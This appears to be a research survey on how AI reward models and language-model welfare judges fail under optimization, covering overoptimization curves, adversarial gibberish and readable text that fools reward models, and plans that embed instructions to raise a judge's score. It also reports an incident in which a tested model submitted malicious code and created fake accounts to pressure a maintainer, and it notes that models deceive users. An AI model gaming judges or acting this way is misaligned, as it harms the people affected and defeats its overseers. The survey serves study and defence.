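### When a value and a surface feature always go together

Adding more ordinary cases would not settle whether a model's idea of welfare is sound. In most care homes, residents who say they are content really are, so examples from those homes cannot show whether the model has learned to value contentment or reports of contentment. A plan to put sedatives in the evening meal would test which one it values, because sedated residents may say they are content when they are not.

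*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) deliberately separates a user's values from the stylistic preferences that accompany them. A model reads a record of choices that a fictional user made between AI assistants. For example, the user might always prefer an assistant that avoids harm and writes formally to one that is fair and writes informally. These choices fit a concern about harm and a taste for formality equally well. The model must then predict the user's choice when the assistant that avoids harm writes informally and the fair one writes formally. The score is the proportion of predictions that follow the value rather than the style, and random guessing would score 0.5.

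They took the values from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of moral duties and from a standard psychological theory of basic values. For the surface features, they had GPT-4o propose contrasts, such as formal and informal address, and kept 20 that people rated as shallow and roughly neutral. They set the choices in eight areas of life, including healthcare and finance, and gave each model records of 5, 20 or 40 past choices.

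Across nine models and 104,725 answers, the predictions followed the underlying value only 30% of the time, ranging from 23% for GPT-4.1 mini to 40% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones overall. Telling the models to go by the underlying value raised the average only to 33%, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%, apparently because they focused on the surface features in their written reasoning. Longer records made no difference, which is unsurprising because when two features always coincide, 40 choices separate them no better than 5.

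A low rate doesn't mean a model answered wrongly, because the record doesn't show what the user cared about, and some people may well care about formality. Ashkinaze and colleagues also tested human participants, who predicted the expected choice 91% of the time, but those participants had been told which value the user held, so there is no human figure for the guess the models had to make. The researchers consider the differences between models more useful than the raw rates, and they describe a record in which the value and the surface feature always coincide as a worst case.

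When the evidence in the experiment fit two readings, the models usually chose the shallow one, although they could accurately match options to values when told which values were involved. A welfare judge with the same tendency would still judge well as long as good lives and their usual signs occurred together, but searching for high scores tends to separate the two. However, the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and predicting a stranger's choice from a few examples is a different task from judging how well someone's life is going. The result is therefore more a reason to test current judges in this way than a finding about them.

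### Utilities read from choices

In their 2025 study of 510 outcomes, described earlier, Mazeika and colleagues inferred what a model values from its choices. They showed the model many pairs of outcomes and asked which it preferred in each, presenting each pair in both orders to cancel any tendency to pick the first. They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the answers.

The statistical model gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for a language model's answers to vary between occasions. The probability of choosing A over B is Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a language model prefers a reopened clinic to a new park 84% of the time, and each outcome has a variance of one half. The denominator is then 1, and since Φ(1) is about 0.84, the clinic's utility is one unit higher. If the language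 model's preferences were circular, with the clinic above the park, the park above a library and the library above the clinic, no set of utilities would fit them well.

Mazeika and colleagues found that such utilities fit the choices of larger models better. Some of the utilities were ugly, including cases where a model valued itself above humans. The method can therefore expose a bad ranking that the model would probably reject if asked about it directly.

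However, coherent preferences can still be unsound. A judge that always ranks sedated contentment above freedom is perfectly coherent, and its consistency leads a search more reliably in the wrong direction. The fitted utilities also cover only the listed outcomes, so a future that a planner has just invented has no utility until someone compares it with the others.

### Barnett's value function and Soares's reply

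Matthew Barnett claimed that GPT-4 was on the way to supplying an adequate "human value function", both because it answers ethical questions well and because it makes its understanding of human values available. An AI might understand which outcomes are good but lie about it or keep silent, whereas GPT-4 gives its judgment when asked, in words that people can check. Barnett considered this progress on a problem that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had described as hard. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares had distinguished specifying the objective from getting a machine to maximize it, and had expressed concern about both.

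Barnett suggested that GPT-4 could identify concepts "robustly worth optimizing for" nearly as well as ordinary people can. Soares replied that ordinary people can't do this, at least not directly and not in a form suitable for connecting to a superintelligent optimizer. If he is right, GPT-4's similarity to ordinary people is not reassuring.

Barnett then asked what hope there is of a good outcome if only extraordinary people, or nobody, can name such a concept. The view seemed a little silly to Barnett if even groups of people who deliberate together fail at it. Soares replied that sufficiently careful people can succeed indirectly. Instead of describing a good future themselves, they would direct the machine to whatever people would want if they knew more and had thought about it for longer.

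This makes the outcome depend on the person or system whose reflection the machine is supposed to follow. Soares expects that pointing a superintelligence at a language model's version of human reflection would go significantly worse than pointing it at a careful human, because small faults in how the model does philosophy would compound into large differences. He also suggested testing whether a model could arrive at the idea of indirection unaided. Joe Carlsmith has since questioned whether a model's values need to generalize so exactly.

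Barnett and Soares argued from much the same evidence, which was that GPT-4 gives sensible answers to people's questions. That evidence supports a point of Barnett's that usually gets too little credit. Before such models existed, nobody had a function that took a plain-English description of almost any situation and returned a reasonable verdict on it. But neither Barnett nor Soares offered a case in which an optimizer had worked against the answers. The prediction that small faults compound is about a superintelligence, and it may have little bearing on a judge choosing among 1,000 care-home plans. Most uses of welfare judges fall somewhere between a chat question and a superintelligence, and neither argument settles what happens in those cases.

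### Normal faces and maximal faces

A dispute about pictures of faces bears more directly on search. Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, used faces to question the idea that a machine's version of human values would leave out something vital. Faces are complicated and nobody wrote down a definition, yet image generators learned them from examples, and the faces they produce have noses. She suggested that machines might learn human values the same way. Soares objected that one should ask such a system for the "faciest possible thing" and see whether the result still looks human.

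The two of them were thinking of different operations. A generator turns random noise into pictures that resemble its training pictures, so it samples from a distribution made up almost entirely of normal faces. A detector scores any picture on how face-like it is. Maximizing that score means searching through all possible arrangements of pixels, most of which look like nothing anybody has photographed. Early experiments of this kind, such as Google's DeepDream, produced strange images.

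A commenter on the exchange objected that "the faciest possible thing" could just as well mean the picture at the densest point of the generator's distribution. Setting a face generator's random inputs to zero produces something close to that picture, and the result is an ordinary face. Another commenter replied that this is the wrong comparison. Someone who wants a very good essay has no use for the most probable one, which would be a single word or, if the length is fixed, one word repeated. They need a way to judge how good an essay is that stays accurate as they search for better ones. Similarly, a function that scores futures is of little use unless someone chooses between futures by their scores.

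A third participant defended Grace's analogy by proposing that a planner could also work by sampling. It would combine a model of realistic futures with a judge of their value, much as some image systems combine a general image model with a classifier that steers it towards the requested subject. Because the planner would draw from realistic futures, it would avoid the bizarre cases that the judge gets wrong.

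The earlier care-home example, in which one scenario in 10,000 is worth −2 but scores about 8, shows how much this helps. This time the planner draws a single scenario, and each extra point of score multiplies a scenario's chance of selection by some factor k.

| Factor k per point of score | Chance of drawing a flawed scenario | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (score ignored) | 0.01% | 0 |
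| 2 | 2% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 71% | −1.0 |
| 8 | 99.5% | −2.0 |

At k = 2, the eight extra points multiply a flawed scenario's odds by roughly 2⁸, or 256, so flawed scenarios that start at a rate of one in 10,000 remain uncommon. At k = 4, the factor is about 65,000, which more than offsets their initial rarity. (The exact figures also account for the spread of scores around each average.) Sampling and maximizing are therefore two ends of one scale, and a planner that samples with a strong enough preference for high scores runs into the same flaw as one that maximizes.

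The table also supports the second commenter's objection that staying close to the familiar means giving up quality. With k = 2 the planner gains 0.6, while the best of 1,000 scenarios in the earlier example was worth 1.9. This loss hardly matters for faces, since they are common among pictures. The commenter expected it to matter a great deal for planning, reasoning that most really good futures would look strange to us now. As a test, the commenter proposed training an image model on everything except faces, then steering it towards faces with a classifier. They predicted that getting good faces this way would be fiddly or impossible, and that many would look nightmarish.

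The defender of sampling was not persuaded, because people plan for unfamiliar futures without much difficulty. In this view, a planner could learn about new territory from its own attempts, and developers could keep improving the judge alongside it. Another commenter saw a danger if the judge stops improving, and compared it to the detector used to train an image generator. If the detector stops learning while the generator keeps training against it, the generator should start producing odd pictures that the detector accepts. Welfare judges may be especially vulnerable to this, because new human verdicts on unfamiliar futures are expensive.

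Nobody in the exchange reported running the experiment with the missing faces. It would be informative about steered sampling, although a bad result would not show whether the image model or the classifier had failed. Either way, Grace's point about learning holds, since systems do learn complicated human concepts from examples without anyone listing the parts. Grace did not claim that detectors withstand a search, as one participant noted while doubting that safety requires detectors to be that robust.

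### Value loading and jailbreaks

By 2025 some people went further than Barnett. JD Pressman, who writes about language models and has built agents with them, declared the "value loading problem" basically solved. This is the problem, named in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), of getting a general AI to adopt and act on human values before it becomes too powerful to correct. Bostrom saw no way to express a concept such as happiness in program code. Pressman argued that developers no longer have to, since they can train a network that has the concept and use that network to specify a goal.

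A critic replied that all language models can be jailbroken, meaning that someone can write an input that makes them abandon their trained restraint. The critic argued that a system has not internalized good values if a piece of text can push it into bad behaviour, so language models haven't internalized them and the problem as Bostrom posed it remains unsolved. The critic did grant that models understand human values to some extent and by default behave as if they preferred them.

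Pressman conceded part of this, saying that "generalize" would have been a better word than "internalize" and that "solved" was probably an overstatement, made in frustration at people who talked as though nothing had changed. But Pressman kept the main claim, arguing that describing values is a different task from holding them firmly, and that people can describe the values of those they disagree with. A developer could therefore use a model's description of human values to direct another system, even if some prompt would make either one misbehave. Pressman also expected jailbreaks to become rarer once developers had a strong reason to prevent them.

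The argument from jailbreaks applies differently to a welfare judge than it does in this exchange, because whether the judge has taken human values to heart matters less than whether some text makes it give a high score to a bad outcome. Jailbreaks are relevant evidence because people find them by trying one wording after another until the model complies. They prove that a model can behave well on ordinary prompts and still fail in ways that a determined searcher can find. But someone looking for a jailbreak can write anything, including strings of nonsense, and is trying to change the model's conduct. A planner that must submit a readable plan for a care home has less freedom, and the score it is trying to raise may be easier or harder to change than a refusal.

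Pressman, the optimist in this dispute, is close to the sceptics on the effect of search itself. Pressman has warned that naively training a system against a language-model evaluator will certainly give bad results, and describes the problem as having gone from practically impossible to merely tricky. Part of the solution would be to measure how much optimization a representation of human goals can withstand and to stop the search before it gets that far. Pressman therefore doesn't expect good judgment on ordinary cases to survive unlimited search, and thinks developers have to find the limit.

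### A natural concept of the good

David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency who writes as davidad, makes the bolder claim that leading models have moved from imitating human values to understanding goodness itself. In *dialogue is there a natural abstraction of good*, he and Alfour debate whether goodness is a "natural abstraction", a concept that very different minds would arrive at because it fits the way things are. Dalrymple thinks it is, and argues that the leading models "grokked" it somewhere between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In his view, the most efficient way to become capable involves learning nearly all human concepts and then correcting them into something more coherent.

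Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 Dalrymple lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment research. Others share his optimism. In another dialogue, *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, Vals says that language models scaled up to superintelligence would probably not kill everyone. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, one of the researchers behind *Catastrophic Goodhart*, told Transformer about leaving a job in AI safety because there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work.

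Dalrymple's position, if correct, gives the best reason of those described here to expect a welfare judge that does well on ordinary cases to do well on optimized ones too. When a planner invents a future unlike any that people have discussed, a judge that imitates human verdicts has nothing to imitate, but one that has grasped the concept behind the verdicts could still apply it, just as somebody who understands multiplication can multiply numbers nobody has multiplied before.

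Dalrymple's evidence for it is hard to share, however. He says his confidence returned over a year of talking to language models about the subject. In his view, existing benchmarks capture the concept poorly and question-and-answer benchmarks don't capture it at all, but a person with more than a thousand hours of experience can get a good sense of a new model in about two hours. He openly acknowledges how suspicious this might look, and recommends that some morally serious people stay away from language models so that their judgment remains independent.

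He also concedes that language models still often try to deceive their users, and he would not trust them in critical systems without formal verification. He blames the deception partly on training for coding tasks that rewarded cheating, and partly on the hostile instructions companies give their models. He compares the models to a calculus student who understands differentiation but still makes mistakes in an exam. Such a student makes different mistakes from one who has only memorized the rules, and is more likely to outgrow them.

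Gabriel Alfour, his opponent in the debate, denies that any human or machine has discovered such a concept. He argues that people's moral sense works only in situations close to ordinary experience and fails badly outside them. If morality were like integration in calculus, as Dalrymple suggested, it would by now have a standard definition and whole classes of solved problems. Alfour finds instead that models contradict themselves from one prompt to the next. He thinks long conversations with a model are poor evidence because they also change the person having them. He would give more weight to an impression formed by putting models into many realistic moral situations and classifying what they did.

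Alfour thinks it is easier for a model to learn what people take to be good than to learn what is good, and that failures therefore become harder to notice as models improve. The judgments of a model that had learned only what people take to be good would match those of its human examiners in every ordinary test. A search for the scenarios it rates highest would turn up futures that quite possibly look excellent to the examiners too, whether or not they were good.

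Alfour and Dalrymple expect different results from an optimized scenario. Hours of friendly conversation can't show which of them is right, because a model that imitates human verdicts and a model that has the real concept would both converse well. Dalrymple's own account of the failures gives some reason for doubt. If a hostile system prompt can draw a model away from the good, the wording of a plan may do the same to a model judging it. The calculus comparison doesn't remove this doubt, because a search for high scores finds the cases the model misjudges, which correspond to the exam questions the student gets wrong.

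### Judgment and conduct

A 2026 incident illustrates Dalrymple's distinction between what a model understands and how it behaves. In July the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, on a cybersecurity task with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says that no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026) describes replays of the scenario with an added statement that the target was a real, unrelated person. The rate of attacks did not fall, although the model often answered, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful.

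Anyone who had tested that model only by asking for its opinion would have overestimated how well it would act. The finding supports Soares and Yudkowsky's old argument that knowing what people value is different from acting on it. It also casts doubt on attempts to infer a model's values from its answers to hypothetical choices, since those answers may also differ from what the model does in the middle of a task.

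The case is less discouraging for the use of models as judges. Asking the model separately whether the attack would do harm uses it as a judge of its own conduct, and its answer was often correct. A second copy that reviewed each action before it took effect might have stopped many of the attacks. But the model wrote the malicious code to get past a human maintainer. Its plan was not selected for looking harmless to a reviewing copy, as it would be in a search against that copy.

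## What happens when reward models are optimized against?

Developers have optimized against reward models more heavily than against any other kind of judge, because they routinely train chatbots to score well on them. Almost all of the evidence concerns answers to chat questions rather than descriptions of possible futures.

### From comparisons to a score

A reward model is usually a language model with an extra output for the score, r. Developers fit the scores to people's choices with the formula that Hendrycks and colleagues used for pairs of scenarios, known as the Bradley–Terry formula. It puts the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at

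1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If a reply that comforts a bereaved user scores one point above a reply that lectures, the formula gives a 73% chance that a person will prefer the comforting reply. A two-point gap raises the chance to 88%. Training reduces a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the reply the person chose. With the two-point gap, the penalty is 0.13 if the person chose the comforting reply and 2.13 if they chose the lecture.

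The formula uses only differences between scores, so a score of 8 means nothing by itself, and scores from two reward models aren't comparable. The data constrain scores only for text that resembles the answers people compared. The score of any other text depends on how the model happens to generalize.

The policy is the language model that writes the answers. Developers can leave it unchanged and use best-of-n, or they can train it by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. If λ is the weight on the usual Kullback–Leibler penalty, the ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's score, and rescales so the probabilities sum to one. The sampling planner in the care-home example followed the same rule, multiplying the probability by k = e^(1/λ) for each point of score. Lowering λ from 1.44 to 0.72 raises k from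 2 to 4, and that increase made the planner's average choice worse than a random one.

### The overoptimization curves

Checking a long search against human verdicts would require people to judge a great many answers at every stage. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided this by replacing people with a "gold" reward model of six billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and used those labels to train and check smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against one of the smaller models and used the gold model's score as the reference verdict.

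For best-of-n, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms. If the policy's ordinary answers are ranked by score from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), the best of n answers is n·u^(n−1) times as likely to have rank u as an ordinary answer is. The divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the selected answers, and log u averages −1/n for them, which gives the formula. The result doesn't depend on how good the reward model is.

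| Candidates (n) | Distance | Square root of distance (d) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

With the starting policy's gold score set to zero, two simple curves fit the results:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. Under the first curve, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that value. For example, if α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gold score would peak with about 150 candidates and return to zero with about 24 million. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using searches of up to 1,000 candidates, then tested it with a search of 60,000, and the result matched the curve's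 prediction.

Larger reward models did better. For best-of-n, both α and β changed smoothly with size, while for reinforcement learning a single α fitted every size and only β fell as size increased. Training on more comparisons also gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance, whatever their size. The size of the policy mattered less than Gao and colleagues had expected. A policy with six billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

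Reinforcement learning needed a much larger distance from the original model than best-of-n did to produce the same gain or damage, so distance cannot be used to compare the two methods. The usual penalty for distance had the same effect as stopping training early, although the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

Developers can also collect fresh labels on the policy's latest answers during training and fit a new reward model to them. If they do this k times at regular intervals, and α and β stay the same each time, the second curve implies an extra gold score of βd·log k. Each doubling of k adds 0.69βd, so each additional reward model adds less than the one before. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also says that retraining on new feedback slows overoptimization with diminishing gains.

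### What later work confirmed and changed

The same survey describes the basic pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. It appears even in direct alignment methods, which train the policy on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve fits these methods well, with GPT-4's preferences as the reference. Correcting for answer length, a well-known bias, did not eliminate the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

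Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, trained small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons, and searched up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The highest gold score reached during the search grew in line with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For their smallest reward model, this form explained 99.2% of the variation, against 57.1% for growth in proportion to M. (Growth in proportion to log M fitted almost as well, at 99.0%.)

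This growth is very slow. If the trend continued, repeating the gain made between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. Aouad and colleagues also derive a rule that the search distance should grow in step with log M. Since the distance for best-of-n is roughly log n − 1, the number of candidates can grow about in proportion to the number of comparisons. However, they found each peak by checking the gold score at every stage. Developers who have only the reward model's score can't tell when they have passed the peak.

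The largest revision concerns accuracy on held-out comparisons. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with equal accuracy also withstand optimization equally well. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested how accuracy relates to usefulness in training for judges that write their verdicts as text. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on pairs of Reddit stories, where the story with more votes counts as better, and then trained smaller judges on its verdicts. At every size, the smaller judges that wrote out their reasoning first agreed with the gold judge more often than those that answered immediately.

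When the judges were used to train story-writing policies, the order usually reversed. In seven of eight matched settings, the judges that answered immediately produced the policy with the higher peak rating from the gold judge. The peak gap averaged 126 points on a chess-style rating scale, equivalent to winning about two-thirds of comparisons. In one experiment, a reasoning judge that was 79.2% accurate trained a better policy than a later version that was 82.3% accurate. Larger judges still helped, even when they were larger than the policy.

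Reasoning may not be the cause, because the researchers trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, and the gold judge itself answers immediately. A different judge compared 80 pairs of stories from the competing policies and preferred the immediate judges' policy in 42, close to half. The gold judge's ratings also need some caution because, in one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated stage began with the same line. A person reading a single story would not notice the repetition, and a planner could repeat itself in the same way across every town or care home it planned for.

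### Meaningless text with high scores

The curves show that the score goes wrong, but researchers have to look at what the search finds to learn which texts it goes wrong on. The strangest results come from Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*. They used reinforcement learning to train one language model to get high scores from another, the reward model. The attacking model writes a response, a fixed rule destroys its meaning by replacing its tokens (words and word fragments) with unrelated ones, and the reward model scores the result. The attacking model learns only from that score.

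The main target was an eight-billion-parameter reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. Answers written by GPT-5 scored 17.5 on average. One version of the attack produced text that averaged 33.6 and outscored GPT-5's answer to the same question 97.6% of the time, while a second version averaged 43.8 and did so 100% of the time. The text from both versions consisted of repeated scraps of code and of several languages. On a second reward model, the two versions had success rates of 97.9% and 92.9%.

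Random gibberish averaged −3.4 on the main target and never beat a GPT-5 answer, and the scrambled responses averaged −18.2 before training. In one version of the attack, the first seven-eighths of the text scored only about 7, and adding the last eighth raised the score above 30. A tester who sampled random strings would therefore have found nothing wrong. Kwa and colleagues studied other reward models, and their mostly reassuring results rested partly on such strings. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that such tests are weak evidence of what a trained attacker can find.

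Meaningless text is the easier problem for a welfare judge, because no city council would adopt a page of code fragments as its housing plan, and a simple check for readable prose would reject the page before it reached the judge. The finding still matters if nobody reads the highest-scoring text, as when a planner trains on millions of scores without human review.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, found errors closer to normal writing. They also trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, but rewarded it for answers that scored above average on the target reward model and very low on a second one. The targets were three leading reward models with 27 billion, 70 billion and 340 billion parameters. Human judges agreed that the target had ranked a worse answer above a better one in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases. Simply overoptimizing against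 the same targets produced such errors in roughly 20% of cases.

One target gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the question, another to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. These are mostly readable texts whose faults a person can spot without knowing anything about the subject. Language models were less reliable than people as the reference. On the 70-billion-parameter target, people confirmed 83% of the attacks, while one large language model confirmed only 24%.

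### Readable text with the wrong value

A harder case for a welfare judge is a well-written text that describes something bad for people and still gets a high score. Spelling and grammar checks let it through, and a busy reviewer may too. The plan with sedatives in the evening meal is an example, since a capable planner would probably describe it in excellent prose.

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to this case because it tests reward models directly on a question about value. The study gave ten open reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every possible one-token answer, about 128,000 or 256,000 depending on the model, so it could not miss the highest-scoring one. Many of the top answers were sensible. One small model put "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the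 top, while another from the same developer gave high scores to "freedom" and "opportunity".

The bottom of the rankings was more troubling, because some models gave very low scores to ordinary names for groups of people, such as "homosexuals", as well as to slurs and scraps of code. Christian and colleagues suggest that these words appear disproportionately in answers that people rejected as unsafe, and that the models therefore learned to mark down the words themselves.

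They then compared the models with a website where more than 12,000 people had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. "Black people" ranked about 203rd of more than 7,000 items among humans, but averaged about 6,591st among the models. Overall, a typical model agreed with the human order on about 65% of pairs, and a typical pair of models agreed with each other on about 78%. Agreement was weakest among the 100 items that people ranked lowest, where mistakes could matter most. The models ordered only about 54% of those pairs as people did, and most models placed the Holocaust, last in the human ranking, substantially higher. The website's users don't represent the public, and a one-word answer gives a model little context, so the exact ranks deserve less weight than the overall pattern.

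A welfare judge with this fault would give a town a lower score because its description mentions the minority that lives there. A planner searching for high scores could then raise the score by omitting those people from the description or excluding them from the town. The resulting plan would be fluent and cheerful, and to catch the problem a reader would have to notice that the minority was missing.

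A reward model's scores also depend partly on the language model that developers build it on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Meta's Llama initially favour words about agency, while those built on Google's Gemma favour words about communion, or closeness to others. These biases fade as training on preferences continues. A bias that nobody chose could therefore affect whether the highest-scoring plan for a care home gives residents more independence or more company.

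Christian and colleagues searched for longer answers by using the model's gradients to swap tokens. With one model, the best score for the same question rose from about 4.6 for one token to 9.4 for three. The best longer answers were less readable, often ungrammatical and full of emoji, because the search could use any token and nothing restricted it to normal prose.

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) presents REFORM, a method designed to find answers that a reward model scores wrongly while keeping the text close to normal prose. REFORM starts with a policy trained to write either good answers or bad ones. At each step, it considers only the policy's most likely next words and favours the one that pushes the reward model's score in the wrong direction. This should produce good answers with low scores or bad answers with high ones. Pathmanathan and Huang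 used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to check that the answers were still good or bad as intended.

Most of the errors the search found were readable, but many depended on presentation. In one case, three answers helped the user steal personal data. The two from the original dataset scored 3.4 and 2.8, while a third with spelling mistakes scored 6.0. In another case, a clumsy, wordy refusal scored −3.6. The search is a useful template for testing welfare judges because it begins from an answer of known quality. A tester could start from futures that are clearly bad for the people in them and look for readable versions that score well.

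### How far retraining and ensembles helped

Once researchers have found such errors, they can add them to the training data with the correct preference and retrain the reward model. Bukharin and colleagues did this with reward models of eight billion parameters, adding about 1,000 successful attacks per round. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Policies trained on the new reward models improved for two to three times as many steps before declining as policies trained on conventional ones, but their best quality was only slightly higher.

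Adding more than about 1,000 attacks to the training made the policies worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar. The whole process took 672 hours of processor time instead of 224. The final test used the same attack method as the training, so it doesn't show how the reward models would perform against another method, such as the search for gibberish. Zhang and colleagues tested no defence against their gibberish, but they propose retraining on it as future work.

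REFORM needed about 10% more training data. Pathmanathan and Huang tested the retrained reward models on answers that another language model had padded, misspelled, put partly into capitals or filled with repeated phrases. On average, these changes caused fewer mistakes than before retraining, though capitals caused slightly more. Accuracy on unchanged answers fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another. The researchers chose the four changes in advance and did not rerun their search on the retrained models. They say they don't claim universal robustness.

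An ensemble averages the scores of several reward models, and sometimes also subtracts points when they disagree. This works well against errors that only one model makes. For example, the care-home flaw adds 10 points to a plan worth −2. If one model out of four makes this mistake, averaging shrinks the bonus to 2.5 points and the plan scores about 0.5, far too little to beat the best of 1,000 sound plans. If all four make it, the plan still scores 8, which is enough to beat them.

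Bukharin and colleagues report that earlier studies found ensembles slow reward hacking but don't prevent it. Their own measurements help explain why. Among ordinary answers, disagreement between two reward models had almost no relation to quality (a correlation of −0.05), so penalizing it mostly adds noise. Among the answers found by their attack, the correlation was −0.70, so disagreement was a good warning sign of low quality. But the attack is designed to find disagreement, so it finds only errors that the second reward model doesn't share. Attacks on one large target also transferred weakly or not at all to the others, which suggests that many errors are specific to one model. An ensemble can remove those errors but not shared ones, which are likely when reward models are built on the same language model or trained on the same people's choices.

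### From chat answers to futures

True reward has risen and then fallen with several kinds of training and several families of models, so it would be surprising if a welfare judge were an exception. The creative-writing results are the closest parallel, because stories, like possible futures, have no correct answer to check a judgment against. Those results give developers reason not to choose a welfare judge only by its accuracy on ordinary cases.

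The position of the peak doesn't carry over to welfare judges. The values of α and β belong to particular reward models, so they can't be used to work out how many town plans a welfare judge can safely rank. Gao and colleagues could find the peak because they had defined the gold model's score as the truth. For futures, a gold model would be another welfare judge with untested errors. Gao and colleagues also noted that their set-up leaves out another source of overoptimization, the gap between the labels people give and what they really want. That gap is probably wider for futures, because someone comparing two plans for a city has only the descriptions, whereas someone comparing two recipes can cook them.

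A test of a welfare judge built from the usual attacks on chatbots would also count some of the wrong things as errors. Missing punctuation makes a chat answer worse because the answer is what the user receives, but it doesn't make a described future worse for the people in it. A welfare judge may therefore be correct to give a high score to a badly punctuated account of a good town, though it would be wrong to give one to an elegant account of a bad town.

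In the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between two scores reflects how many people agree, not how much anyone gains. Suppose 99% of people prefer a care home with better biscuits to the same home without them, and 75% prefer one that lets residents come and go freely to one that is slightly safer. The formula puts the first gap at 4.6 points and the second at 1.1. If both improvements start from the same home, it predicts that 97% of people would choose the biscuits over the freedom, even though nobody was asked to compare the two. A planner that maximized this score would spend its budget on whatever people agree about most, even where the benefit is small.

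## What happens when language-model judges are optimized against?

A city that wants a welfare judge can prompt a general-purpose language model to score how good each plan would be for the residents, without training a reward model. Since 2024, researchers have found several ways to raise the scores that such prompted judges give, and some of these exploit features that reward models don't have.

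### How a prompted judge produces a score

A reward model has to be retrained to change its criteria, but a prompted judge receives its criteria as written instructions, often in a list called a rubric. The city can tell it to give most weight to the poorest residents, or to ignore writing style, and can revise those instructions the next day. The judge can also reason in writing before it scores, which might help it detect that a care-home plan puts sedatives in the evening meal.

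*Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (Raina, Liusie and Gales, 2024) describes how to turn a language-model judge's verdicts into scores. When the judge rates one plan at a time, developers can use the number it writes or, if they can see its probabilities, the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. A judge that gives a plan a 20% chance of a 7, a 50% chance of an 8 and a 30% chance of a 9 will most often write 8, but its average is 8.1. The average separates plans that would otherwise tie. It also helps anyone searching for a high score, because an edit that raises the average from 8.1 to 8.2 shows up as progress even though the judge would still usually write 8.

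When the judge compares two plans, developers run each pair in both orders, as Mazeika and colleagues did, and average the results. If plan A wins with probability 0.8 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, its average is 0.7. A plan's score is its average probability of beating the others. In a large search, this takes far more judgments than scoring each plan once. For 1,000 plans, comparing every pair in both orders takes 999,000 judgments instead of 1,000.

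In both formats, the judge receives the instructions and the plan in the same text. It has to use headings and quotation marks to infer where the plan starts and ends, but a plan's author can add headings, quotation marks or instructions of their own.

### Three routes to an undeserved score

The care-home plan that keeps every resident sedated could get its 9.5 because its description leaves out the drugs, which misleads the judge about the facts. It could also get that score with the sedation openly described, if the judge's standard of what is good ranks unbroken contentment above being awake and able to choose, and the plan exploits that ranking.

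The plan may instead address the judge directly. It could contain an order to award full marks, a fake scoring form, or a phrase that raises scores for no good reason. This text contains no information about the residents, so it should not affect a welfare score.

These three failures need different remedies. An investigator who checks the plan against the kitchen's orders can catch the missing drugs, and a program that strips out everything except the description of the home can remove text aimed at the judge. Neither helps when the judge knows the facts and weighs them badly. A search keeps whatever scores highest, whichever failure produced the score, and will probably find the easiest one to exploit first. A judge that was fooled by stray phrases may therefore have other weaknesses that the search never reached.

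### Phrases and forms that raise any score

Raina and colleagues looked for a single phrase that would raise the score of any text it was attached to. They built the phrase one word at a time, trying every word in a vocabulary at the end of some sample texts and keeping the one that raised the average score most. The samples were machine-written summaries and replies in conversations, and the search needed only 40 summaries or 24 replies.

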